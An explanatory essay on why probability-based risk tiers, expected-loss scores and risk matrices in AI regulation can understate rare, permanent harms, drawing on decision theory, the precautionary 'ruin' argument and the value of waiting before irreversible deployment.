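# Why probability-based risk tiers can miss rare, permanent harms in AI regulation

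## What are risk tiers, and what makes a harm permanent?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) laws, company safety policies and government purchasing rules sort systems into risk tiers. A risk tier is a category that determines which duties apply to an AI system or model, such as whether its developer must test it, document it, submit it to an assessor, or keep it off the market. Rules differ by tier because some systems can do much more damage than others. A program that helps decide who receives welfare payments, for example, needs checks that would be unnecessary for a spam filter.

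*Risk levels*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes the four tiers in the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry no particular duties. General-purpose models, the large models behind many different products, fall outside the four tiers and have their own rules.

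A system placed one tier too low can escape an entire set of checks, so it matters which features of a harm affect how systems are sorted. One objection to probability-based tiers is that they give little weight to very unlikely harms, even irreparable ones. This objection depends on someone estimating the probability, and often no one does.

### Three ways of setting a tier

Legislators can define a risk tier by listing the uses that belong in it. The AI Act largely works this way. A company that sells credit-scoring software checks whether credit scoring is on the list, without having to calculate anything.

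A tier can also depend on what a model can do. Developers of the most advanced models test for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers set safeguards. Leading companies' safety frameworks generally include such tests, according to Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

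The remaining method is to use a score or a grid. Canada's federal government adds up points from a questionnaire, and other bodies use a risk matrix, which assigns a rating to each combination of a likelihood band and a severity band.

Of these methods, only the matrix always requires a likelihood rating for the system being assessed. Designers of the other methods considered probability earlier, if they considered it at all, when they chose which uses to list, which abilities to test, or which answers earn points. They can also overlook permanence at that stage, and the omission is harder to notice because a finished list seldom shows the reasoning behind each entry.

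### Severity and recoverability

Probability is how likely a harm is over some period or number of uses. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the two. It doesn't specify how to combine them or whether severity includes how long a harm lasts. The European Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, listed the duration of effects alongside severity in a definition of "significant risk", which suggests that Parliament considered duration separate from severity.

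Recoverability is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can restore the state that existed before a harm. A harm is irreversible if no available means can restore that state.

Specialists disagree about whether recoverability is part of severity. The United Nations' guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), which explains what the UN expects of businesses, includes it. The guide defines an impact as severe if it is grave, affects many people, or is "irremediable", meaning that there are limits on restoring those affected to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), list severity, reversibility and timeframe as separate dimensions of harm. Their list has eleven dimensions and draws on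 more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, take a middle position. They catalogue 66 types of harm and treat reversibility and duration as attributes that change how severe each one is.

Because of this disagreement, two regulators can both rate the "severity" of a hearing injury while one considers lifelong deafness and the other considers only the patient's current condition. Their ratings will look comparable even though they measure different things.

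A more basic difficulty is that the word "irreversible" may exclude nothing. The legal scholar Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Spiekermann (2022) argues in *Irreversible Loss* that a sensible conception of irreversibility avoids this objection. The UN definition already offers one way to avoid it, because it concerns a person's situation rather than the past. A household that loses electricity for an hour never gets the hour back, but its situation is the same as before once the power returns, while a patient who has lost a kidney remains worse off.

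Sunstein also separates two ideas that people conflate when they call a loss irreversible: the value of staying flexible while the future is uncertain, and the loss of something distinctive, even unique, that nothing else can replace. A government that cannot back out of a contract for a computer system has lost flexibility, even if the system is perfectly replaceable. The permanence of a harm depends mainly on the second idea, though flexibility matters in deciding when a regulator should act.

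### Degrees of permanence

Recoverability is a matter of degree. *Severe Human Rights Impact*, the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's definition for companies that report on human rights, describes irremediability as the "ease or otherwise" of restoring people to their earlier enjoyment of a right. Climate negotiators have drawn a sharper line between "damages", which are negative impacts that allow repair or restoration, and "losses", which are those that do not.

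Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, found that distinction too simple and refined it using the philosopher Robert Goodin's work on compensation. They start with what the lost thing was for. If a storm surge kills a farmer's livestock, a payment buys other animals and the farmer goes on farming. Goodin calls this means-replacing compensation, because the victim can pursue exactly the same ends as before. If persistent drought makes farming impossible, a payment can only fund training for another occupation. The farmer may end up as well off, but in a life that someone else's conduct forced on them. Goodin calls this ends-displacing compensation, and Page and Heyward rank it below the means-replacing kind. Neither kind works for some losses, such as an ancestral burial site, which leaves only apology, commemoration and a promise that it will not happen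 again.

Their distinction helps to sort harms into three grades:

- Harm that heals. The earlier state returns, through time, treatment or repair. A wrongly suspended account that the company reopens belongs here, and so does a loss of money that someone pays back in time.
- Harm that money or help can compensate but not undo. A worker who loses the use of a hand can receive a pension and retrain, and may live well, but does not get the hand back.
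- Harm that nobody can undo or compensate. For the person who dies, no payment does either.

Under the United Nations guide, financial compensation is relevant only to the extent that it can restore people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Money is the usual source of confusion between the first two grades, since a regulator may conclude that a harm is reversible just because victims receive compensation.

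The grade depends on both the object and its role in people's lives. Page and Heyward give the example of the caribou that some Inuit groups hunt. Local shops sell other food, but nothing can replace the caribou as part of a way of life with its own skills and knowledge. An AI system that deletes a file raises the same problem on a small scale, since the file may be an invoice that the supplier can send again or the only recording of a dead parent's voice. Outsiders may misjudge which it is. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts this among the reasons for calling a loss irreparable, because even if something can make up for the loss, outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

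Cost and delay can also change a harm's grade. Page and Heyward accept that extreme expense or technical barriers may rule out full compensation. A late payment to a family is harmless if it arrives within the week, but not if the family loses its home while waiting.

### Whose loss counts

Whether a harm is permanent also depends on who bears it. A death is irreversible for the victim, but a society recovers over a generation or two even from enormous numbers of deaths.

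*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks by whether society could recover from them. It defines catastrophic risks as those that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Its examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential, because of extinction or an outcome such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

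By this standard, the Black Death was recoverable because civilisation recovered, although every death was permanent. A rule about permanent harm therefore needs to specify whose recovery counts. If only civilisation's recovery counts, no injury to a patient is ever permanent. If any irreversible loss to anyone counts equally, a single fatal accident and human extinction get the same rating, so the rule needs a separate measure of scale. For most AI regulation, it makes sense to judge permanence by whether the person, community or ecosystem harmed can recover, and then to consider whether society can.

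### Rare, frequent and large harms

A rare permanent harm is an irreversible harm that is unlikely to come from any one system or to happen in any one year. For example, an AI model could help someone make and release a deadly pathogen. Two other kinds of harm are partly similar but raise different problems.

Some permanent harms are frequent. When an AI system leaks personal data and strangers copy it, no one can retrieve the copies. Grey and Segerie list such leaks among the harms that AI already causes, alongside car crashes and biased lending decisions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, documents more than 1,000 cases of harm or near harm. Regulators can count such incidents and tighten the rules in response. Other harms are recoverable but large enough to attract attention. If an AI system that manages a regional power network fails, hundreds of thousands of people may lose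 power, but for nearly all of them the harm ends when the supply returns.

Regulators may have no past cases of a rare, permanent harm to study and no chance to repair it afterwards. They then have to act on an argument about what might happen, which is weaker evidence than a record of past cases.

### Three hypothetical systems

Three invented systems make these differences easier to follow.

The benefits-triage tool sorts welfare applications and flags some for closer review. It makes mistakes fairly often, and each one delays a payment to someone entitled to it. A caseworker can reverse the decision and pay the arrears. The harm is recoverable as long as appeals are quick, which depends on the office and its staff as much as on the software.

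The medical tool recommends doses of a drug that can destroy a patient's hearing if the dose is too high. Suppose it causes this injury once in 100,000 uses. A hospital that uses the tool 2,000 times a year would expect one case in fifty years, and its staff might reasonably never think about the risk. Across 500 such hospitals, the national regulator would expect ten cases every year. Compensating these patients would not restore their hearing.

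The general-purpose model answers questions and writes software for millions of people. Very rarely, it could give a malicious user the help that makes a mass-casualty attack possible. Chin breaks this kind of risk into a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). The same capabilities are also useful in medical research, so their presence does not mean that harm will follow. There have been too few past attacks to estimate a frequency, and the deaths could not be undone.

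The same risk tier can include systems whose errors are correctable and systems whose errors cause permanent harm. The Bundesnetzagentur gives both welfare benefit assessments and medical devices as examples of strictly regulated applications. A caseworker can correct the typical error in a benefit assessment, but the worst medical device errors cause harm that no doctor can undo. This does not prove that the tiers are flawed, since strict duties may suit both applications.

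### Two forms of the complaint

The complaint that tiers miss permanent harm can mean either of two things, and they call for different repairs.

Treating recoverability as part of severity may obscure it. Grey and Segerie reproduce a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", where the top grade covers death and any permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Permanence affects only the top grade. A broken leg that heals and the lifelong loss of hearing in one ear would probably both count as endurable, and no later step could distinguish them. The UN guide also includes irremediability in severity, but it lists it as a separate factor and treats severity as the main consideration in human rights risk, ahead of probability.

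A reporting framework can also omit recoverability altogether. Perset and Aranda wrote in 2024 that a planned OECD framework for reporting AI incidents would address reversibility. But none of the 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) concerns whether the harm can be reversed. They were chosen from 88 candidates because they appeared in at least three of four existing sources or were judged essential, a method that favours whatever earlier databases already recorded. Someone filing a report can note that a company took remedial action, but this does not show whether the action worked. Irreversibility enters only indirectly, through the severity grade, because the OECD's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The framework does not assign risk tiers, but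 its purposes include helping policymakers to identify high-risk systems, and they will have to do so from reports that do not distinguish an injury that healed from one that did not.

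## When does combining probability and severity hide a permanent loss?

The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. The product is the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss over a very long run of years.

Suppose one AI system has a 10% chance each year of causing a loss of 1 unit, which people can recover within months. Another has a 0.001% chance each year of causing a permanent loss of 10,000 units. The first system's expected loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units a year. The second's is 0.00001 × 10,000, which is also 0.1 units a year. A regulator who sorts systems by expected loss would put both in the same tier.

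Over fifty years the frequent loss happens about five times, and people recover each time. The rare loss has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in that period, but if it does, the 10,000 units are lost permanently. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare, very damaging event with a frequent, minor one. They prefer to list every scenario with its probability and damage, and to draw a curve showing how likely damage of each size or worse is, which would look very different for the two systems.

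A regulator may have good reason to treat the systems alike if the figure of 10,000 already covers everything bad about the loss, including its permanence. The average misleads when the same total damage is worse if it comes all at once. In *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, Mamuji and Etkin (2019) imagine a community facing two risks, each of which destroys an average of 1% of its assets a year. One destroys 1% every year, which the community can live with indefinitely. The other destroys everything about once a century, so the community may have nothing left to rebuild with. Mamuji and Etkin say that treating the two risks as equal is a "false equivalence".

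### How duration adds up

Assessors can also make a mistake before they multiply probability by severity, by recording how bad a harm is when it happens but not how long it lasts. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it persists. They suggest that this would also improve the assessment of ordinary local harms.

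The simplest way to estimate the harm people are living with at any moment is to multiply the rate of new cases by the severity of each and by how long each lasts. Suppose the benefits-triage tool delays 1,000 payments a year by one month each. About 83 people are then waiting for money at any time, in the first year and in the thirtieth, because old cases end as fast as new ones begin. The medical tool deafens ten patients a year across its 500 hospitals. Ten people are living with the injury after one year, 100 after ten years and 300 after thirty, less any who have died. They outnumber the people waiting for payments by the end of the ninth year, even though neither tool has become less accurate. A regulator who looked only at the first year would have been more concerned about the benefits tool.

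Because injured patients eventually die, the number living with the injury levels off, at about 300 if they live for thirty more years on average. Losses that outlast any individual, such as the extinction of species, keep accumulating without such a limit.

Some scoring formulas include duration but can still hide a permanent loss. Mamuji and Etkin describe the formula Kansas used to rank disasters, which weights probability at 45%, magnitude at 30%, warning time at 15% and duration at 10%. Duration seems to mean the length of the event, since they object that a drought has no clear beginning or end. An earthquake would score low on duration even though the deaths it causes are permanent.

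### Accumulation across systems

Regulators usually rate one system at a time, which can make a large combined risk look negligible. Suppose 1,000 systems are in use, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a permanent harm. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 minus the chance that no system causes one in any year: 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 39%.

| What the assessor looks at | Chance of at least one permanent harm |
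|---|---|
| One system for one year | 0.001% |
| One system for 50 years | 0.05% |
| 1,000 systems for one year | 1% |
| 1,000 systems for 50 years | 39% |

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of failure stays the same and that one system's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. But systems built on the same model may share a flaw and fail together. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 fail or none does. The chance of any failure in fifty years then drops to 0.05%, but a failure causes 1,000 permanent harms at once. The expected number of harms is 0.5 in both cases, even though a single harm was fairly likely before and the only possible outcome now is an unlikely mass harm. This is worse if society can absorb the harms one at a time but not all together.

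Some evidence suggests that AI systems do not fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered 568 questions about future events, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the models may have seen a few of the outcomes in training, which would affect those figures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure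 Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

Wrong quiz answers are very different from fatal accidents, so these correlations can't be applied to permanent harms. But they are a reason not to assume by default that systems fail independently, and a regulator who relies on the 39% figure should also ask how many systems could fail on the same day.

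### What risk matrices lose

A risk matrix replaces numbers with bands, which discards information that matters most for extreme harms. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that they can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression.

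Suppose the top severity band is "over €100 million". A loss of just over €100 million and a loss of €10 trillion both belong in it. If each has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, they fall in the same cell and get the same rating, although the expected loss is about €100,000 a year for the first and €10 billion a year for the second. Someone who sees only the rating can't tell that the expected losses differ by a factor of 100,000.

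Risk matrices for AI can have the same defect, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accepts matrices as a method. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an illustrative matrix with five levels each for likelihood and severity. The lowest likelihood level covers anything under 1%, and the top severity level starts at one death or $10 million of damage. An assessor multiplies the two levels and gives most attention to the highest scores. A 0.5% chance of killing a million people would score 5 (1 × 5), the same as an almost certain mild inconvenience (5 × 1). A harm at the middle level on both scales would score 9 (3 × 3).

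This is not always the result of careless design. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains a proof from Cox's paper, which asks for three things from a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one.
- A slight rise in probability and severity never takes a risk straight from green to red.
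- Risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the extremes.

In a matrix that meets these conditions, every cell in the lowest-probability row must be green, including the cell for the worst harms. The lowest probability band starts at zero, so each of these cells contains some risks with almost no expected loss. That means none of them can be red, and the other conditions rule out yellow.

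A designer who wants improbable catastrophes to rate higher therefore has to give up some consistency. The US military standard 882C does this by giving an improbable catastrophe a medium rating, in a grid reproduced in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021). Ohio's emergency planners made the opposite choice. Mamuji and Etkin found that events with "little to no probability in next 100 years" could not rank above 2 on Ohio's five-point scale, whatever their impact. A nuclear accident that destroyed the state would have ranked below coastal flooding. In five other states, including Illinois and Louisiana, the lowest probability band included yearly chances above 10%, so an event expected once a decade could fall in the same band as one expected once in ten thousand years.

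Matrices also provide no way to add up ratings. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends matrices to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, but warns that two risks in the lowest category do not necessarily amount to one in the next category up. An agency with 1,000 green ratings therefore cannot tell from those ratings that it faces a 39% chance of a permanent harm.

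The errors can also overrate rarer harms relative to frequent ones. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under the military standard, the frequent leak would be rated medium and the weekly leak high, although the frequent leak releases more than five times as much fuel.

It is less clear how often such mistakes happen in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's criticisms on data about twelve infections that donated blood can carry. A single "low" rating covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, as Cox had predicted. But the matrix ranked none of the real infections in the wrong order, and the researchers could produce a reversal only by generating extra data points. They recommend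 that decision-makers consult matrices but not base decisions on them alone.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues go further than Cox and argue that for some harms nobody should weigh probabilities against benefits at all. They take the idea of ruin from insurance and gambling, where a player who loses everything cannot return to the game. A small chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but the same reasoning applies to the next one. If each exposure carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after about 46,000.

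They combine this with their measure of harm as destruction added up over time. If the destruction lasts forever, the sum is infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit could outweigh the expected harm. Anyone who wants to go ahead with such an activity would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

Taleb and colleagues limit their argument to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system, so it covers fewer cases than its language may suggest. They include genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants, and exclude small amounts of nuclear power, whose damage is local and well studied. Their limit would also exclude the medical tool, since one patient's deafness does not spread to others. Of the three hypothetical systems, only the general-purpose model comes close to meeting both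 conditions.

Several critics reject treating a harm as infinite. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the physician Steven Novella says he would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth for an experiment that could give the world cheap fusion power. He also asks whether any permanent harm, however small, should count as infinite. A permanent scar, for example, is a minor harm.

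Other objections concern the risks of the alternatives. In *gmos and the precautionary principle* (2014), the economist Jayson Lusk compares the argument to an experiment without a control group, because it never shows that farming without GM crops is safer. Lusk adds that the same reasoning could support the crops, since over enough time one of them might also bring enormous benefits. Kaplan and Garrick made a related point about nuclear reactors in 1981. They agreed with critics of reactor safety studies that no list of accident scenarios is complete, but wrote that this is equally true of any plan to do without reactors.

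The Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs* objects that none of the studies cited against GM crops points to ruin on the scale that the argument requires. If a bare possibility of ruin is enough, anyone can block a project by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *The Precautionary Principle*, the project page of Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, denies that their principle has anything to do with Pascal's wager, the related argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward should decide what we do. For AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities of disaster people have claimed are very far from tiny.

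The objection about alternatives is the strongest. Withholding a general-purpose model could also leave the world exposed to catastrophe, for example if the model would have helped researchers stop a pandemic. Both choices then have an infinite expected harm, so the calculation cannot rank them. The point about repetition is sounder, but it depends on the chance of ruin staying constant. If that chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never reaches 2%. The argument still gives a good reason to limit repeated exposure and keep reducing the yearly chance, which is a weaker conclusion than a ban.

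### How far a full calculation solves the problem

Defenders of expected loss can accept nearly all these examples and still deny that using probability causes the problem. They can argue that assessments miss permanent harms because assessors cap the severity scale, ignore duration and rate one system at a time. A full calculation would leave severity uncapped, count how long each harm lasts and assess systems together.

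The medical tool's injuries look negligible at any one hospital. But if each of the ten patients injured in a year lives another thirty years, every year of use adds 300 years of deafness, compared with about 83 years of waiting for the benefits tool. The chance of injury per use is the same whether we look at one hospital or at the total, so the low probability did not hide the harm.

Krisper concludes that assessors should replace matrices with ranges and probability distributions, which lead to a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of loss. A smaller change is to keep the matrix and extend its scales. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis to cover the full range of outcomes people consider possible.

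Adding up all the risks does not always favour more precaution. Martin and Pindyck (2015) found in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging potential catastrophes one at a time can lead to policies that are far from optimal. Even if preventing each one is worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be.

The defence is right that using probability does not always hide permanence, but it works less well as practical advice because someone has to choose the severity numbers. Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, a common infection in their lowest severity category, a severity of 10. About one blood donor in a million carried HIV, and about three in ten carried TT virus. Multiplying gives HIV a score of 0.1 and TT virus a score of 3, so HIV, a lifelong and at the time often fatal infection, scores thirty times lower. The order would reverse if one case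 of HIV counted as more than 300,000 cases of TT virus instead of 10,000. No data can settle which figure is right, and a reader who sees only the final scores would not know that anyone had to choose.

The same applies to losses that are worse when they happen all at once. Taleb and colleagues point out that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. An assessor can include this in the severity figure, but a simple count of deaths or euros leaves it out. The Swiss engineering academy SATW notes that many people consider it inappropriate to simply multiply probability by severity when the damage is very large, and gives the nuclear sector as an example.

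Estimates of very small probabilities are also less reliable than estimates of larger ones. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The paper argues that a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious error is, if anything, optimistic, given how often journals would retract papers if all of them were closely checked.

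An error of this kind hardly matters for likely events. In an example from Ord and colleagues, an allowance for error moves an estimate from 10% to 10.001%, or from 0.001% to 0.002%. The original estimates match the probabilities of the two systems at the start of this section. With the allowance, the expected frequent loss stays at about 0.1 units a year, while the expected rare, permanent loss doubles to 0.2. The two systems looked equal only because the calculation treated both probabilities as equally reliable.

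Kaplan and Garrick would answer that a shortage of data is no reason to give up on probability, which they define as a degree of belief that people can hold even about events that have never happened. This is a fair answer, but it works better for harms that people can recover from. If officials underestimate how often the benefits tool delays payments, they will learn of the error from complaints within months and can pay what is owed. But if they underestimate the chance that a general-purpose model helps cause mass deaths, they will learn of it from the deaths themselves. This is one reason waiting for better information can have a value of its own.

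Finally, two systems with the same expected loss can need quite different rules, so a regulator cannot choose duties from that score alone, even if it is accurate. A faster appeals process would reduce the benefits tool's expected loss by shortening the delays it causes. It would not help a patient who has already lost their hearing, because only a safeguard before the dose could have protected them.

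## Why can it pay to wait before a step that cannot be undone?

Officials who expect to know more next year have a reason to postpone a decision they could not reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, writing in the same year, studied this problem for the development of wild land. They showed that the usual comparison of costs and benefits goes wrong when the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible and better information is expected. It can then be right to postpone a project even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Economists call this reason for waiting the irreversibility effect.

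The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a government could turn into farmland. The government can keep the forest for now and still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing. If the forest turns out to contain very valuable genetic information, keeping it for good is worth 320 and clearing it later is worth only 140. If the forest turns out to be ordinary, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it later is still worth 140. A government that waits to learn which kind of forest it has can keep a valuable one or clear an ordinary one, instead of having to choose today without knowing.

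### A two-period example

Suppose an AI system gives society a benefit of 1 unit in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it proves harmful in the second. If it does and nobody can withdraw it, society loses 15 units in that period instead of gaining 1. At the start of the second period, before any harm occurs, everyone learns whether the system is harmful.

| Choice today | If the system is safe (90%) | If it is harmful (10%) | Expected value |
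|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 15 = −14 | 0.4 |
| Wait, then deploy only if it is safe | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deploy now and withdraw if it is harmful | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1.9 |

If the system can't be withdrawn, a regulator who compares only "deploy" with "never deploy" will deploy it, because deploying is worth 0.4 and never deploying is worth 0. But waiting is worth 0.9, because it gives up 1 unit of benefit in the first period and avoids a 10% chance of losing 15 units, an average loss of 1.5. The calculation uses only averages, so the regulator doesn't need to be risk-averse to prefer waiting.

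Quasi-option value is the value of keeping a choice open when waiting brings information. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as what waiting is worth to someone who expects to learn, minus what it is worth to someone who doesn't. A regulator who waited and learned nothing would expect to lose 0.6 by deploying in the second period (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6), so would never deploy and would end up with 0. Waiting is worth 0.9 to a regulator who expects to learn, so the quasi-option value is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The OECD uses the same name for the net gain from waiting over the best immediate choice, which is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Both definitions lead to the same decision here.

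Comparing only "deploy" with "never deploy" can also make a regulator too cautious. If the chance of harm is 20%, deploying now is worth −1.2, so the regulator would reject the system permanently. Waiting is worth 0.8 because the system will probably turn out to be safe, so delaying deployment is better than banning it.

At a 5% chance of harm, however, deploying now is worth 1.2 and waiting only 0.95. Waiting is better when the probability of harm multiplied by the loss is greater than the first-period benefit given up. With a loss of 15, the probability must be above 1 in 15. For waiting to be better when the probability is 1 in 100,000, the loss would have to be more than 100,000 times the benefit of one period. Applying quasi-option value therefore still requires an estimate of how bad a rare permanent harm would be.

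### What a single rating leaves out

In both table rows that begin with "Deploy now", the system has a 10% chance of being harmful and causes a loss of 15 if it is harmful and stays in use. An assessor who rated the system on those two numbers would put it in the same tier in both cases, although deployment is worth 0.4 in one and 1.9 in the other.

The assessor could fix this by treating withdrawal as a safeguard and lowering the rating where withdrawal works. But the rating would still not show whether to deploy now or wait, because it describes the system at a single date. That choice depends on what people will learn by next year and what they will still be able to do about it, which the rating doesn't include.

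The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, using a model that treats recoverability as a separate quantity. In the model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology, which may turn out to have many harmful uses. If this disaster happens, each sector that has already switched has some chance of being unable to switch back. Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the technology only if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of a disaster and the chance that the sector gets stuck. If a sector can always switch back, the expected loss is zero, and it should adopt the technology as soon as doing so raises output.

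In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as time passes without a disaster. When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because they assume that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt it too quickly. A regulator can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

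### Where the information comes from

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose a first-period test in the two-period example detects a harmful system only half the time. Waiting and then deploying if the test finds nothing is worth 0.15, less than the 0.4 from deploying at once. The test must catch at least two-thirds of harmful systems for waiting to be the better choice.

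Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge about harms arrives over time, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harms only through real use. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best amount of early adoption, compared with no learning.

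| Source of information | If people can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | More early adoption | Less if they expect a net benefit, possibly more if they expect a net harm |
| The lab | No change | Less if they expect a net benefit, no change if they expect a net harm |

The case for delay is weaker when only use reveals the harm. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have the system. If we apply this assumption to the two-period example, and the system cannot be withdrawn from its first users, the best choice is to release it to about 83% of users at first. That is worth 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.4 from releasing it to everyone. Withholding it from everyone reveals nothing about the harm and is worth 0.

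Rare harms are especially hard to learn about in this way. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the medical tool deafens one patient in 100,000, and that otherwise it deafens nobody. If one hospital uses it 2,000 times in a year without an injury, the regulator's estimate that it is harmful should fall only to 49.5%. A year of use at all 500 hospitals would almost settle the question, but if the tool is harmful, about ten patients would have lost their hearing by then.

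For the general-purpose model, learning from real use would be too dangerous, so a regulator has to rely mainly on tests before release. Gans expects lab testing to work well when a product behaves the same way outside the lab, citing drugs and building codes as examples. It works less well when the outcome depends on how people respond to the technology. A test may show that a model can help someone build a weapon, but not how many people will try.

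Few researchers have measured how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. A survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found that the chance to learn more before committing was worth more than 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement. Neither result gives a figure that a regulator could apply to AI.

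### When learning favours less caution

In the two-period example the choice is all or nothing. Regulators often have to decide how much of something to allow, and then the prospect of learning can favour less caution. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition that determines whether better information later is a reason to do less now or more. It depends on which way the curve bends when the future value of doing slightly more today is plotted against beliefs about the danger.

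Epstein's condition is hard to apply to harms that build up over time, such as pollution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a case in which people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on their total consumption, and scientists will know more about it in the second period. The paper examines whether people should consume less today because this research is coming.

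Expecting better information can make people less cautious today, because they will be able to adjust their consumption to the real danger and so will be better off later on average. But they will also respond more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future more variable, and prudent people cut back now to prepare for that. Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. Risk aversion (−v″/v′) measures how much people dislike uncertain outcomes, and prudence (−v‴/v″) measures how much they save when the future becomes less certain, where v is the function that turns consumption into wellbeing.

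For one common family of such functions, this means a standard measure of risk aversion has to be below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of it from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear from the evidence whether this condition holds. In their simulations with a value of 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove the toxic stock later. With a value of 2, better information raised early consumption when people could remove the stock later, but could raise or lower it when they could not.

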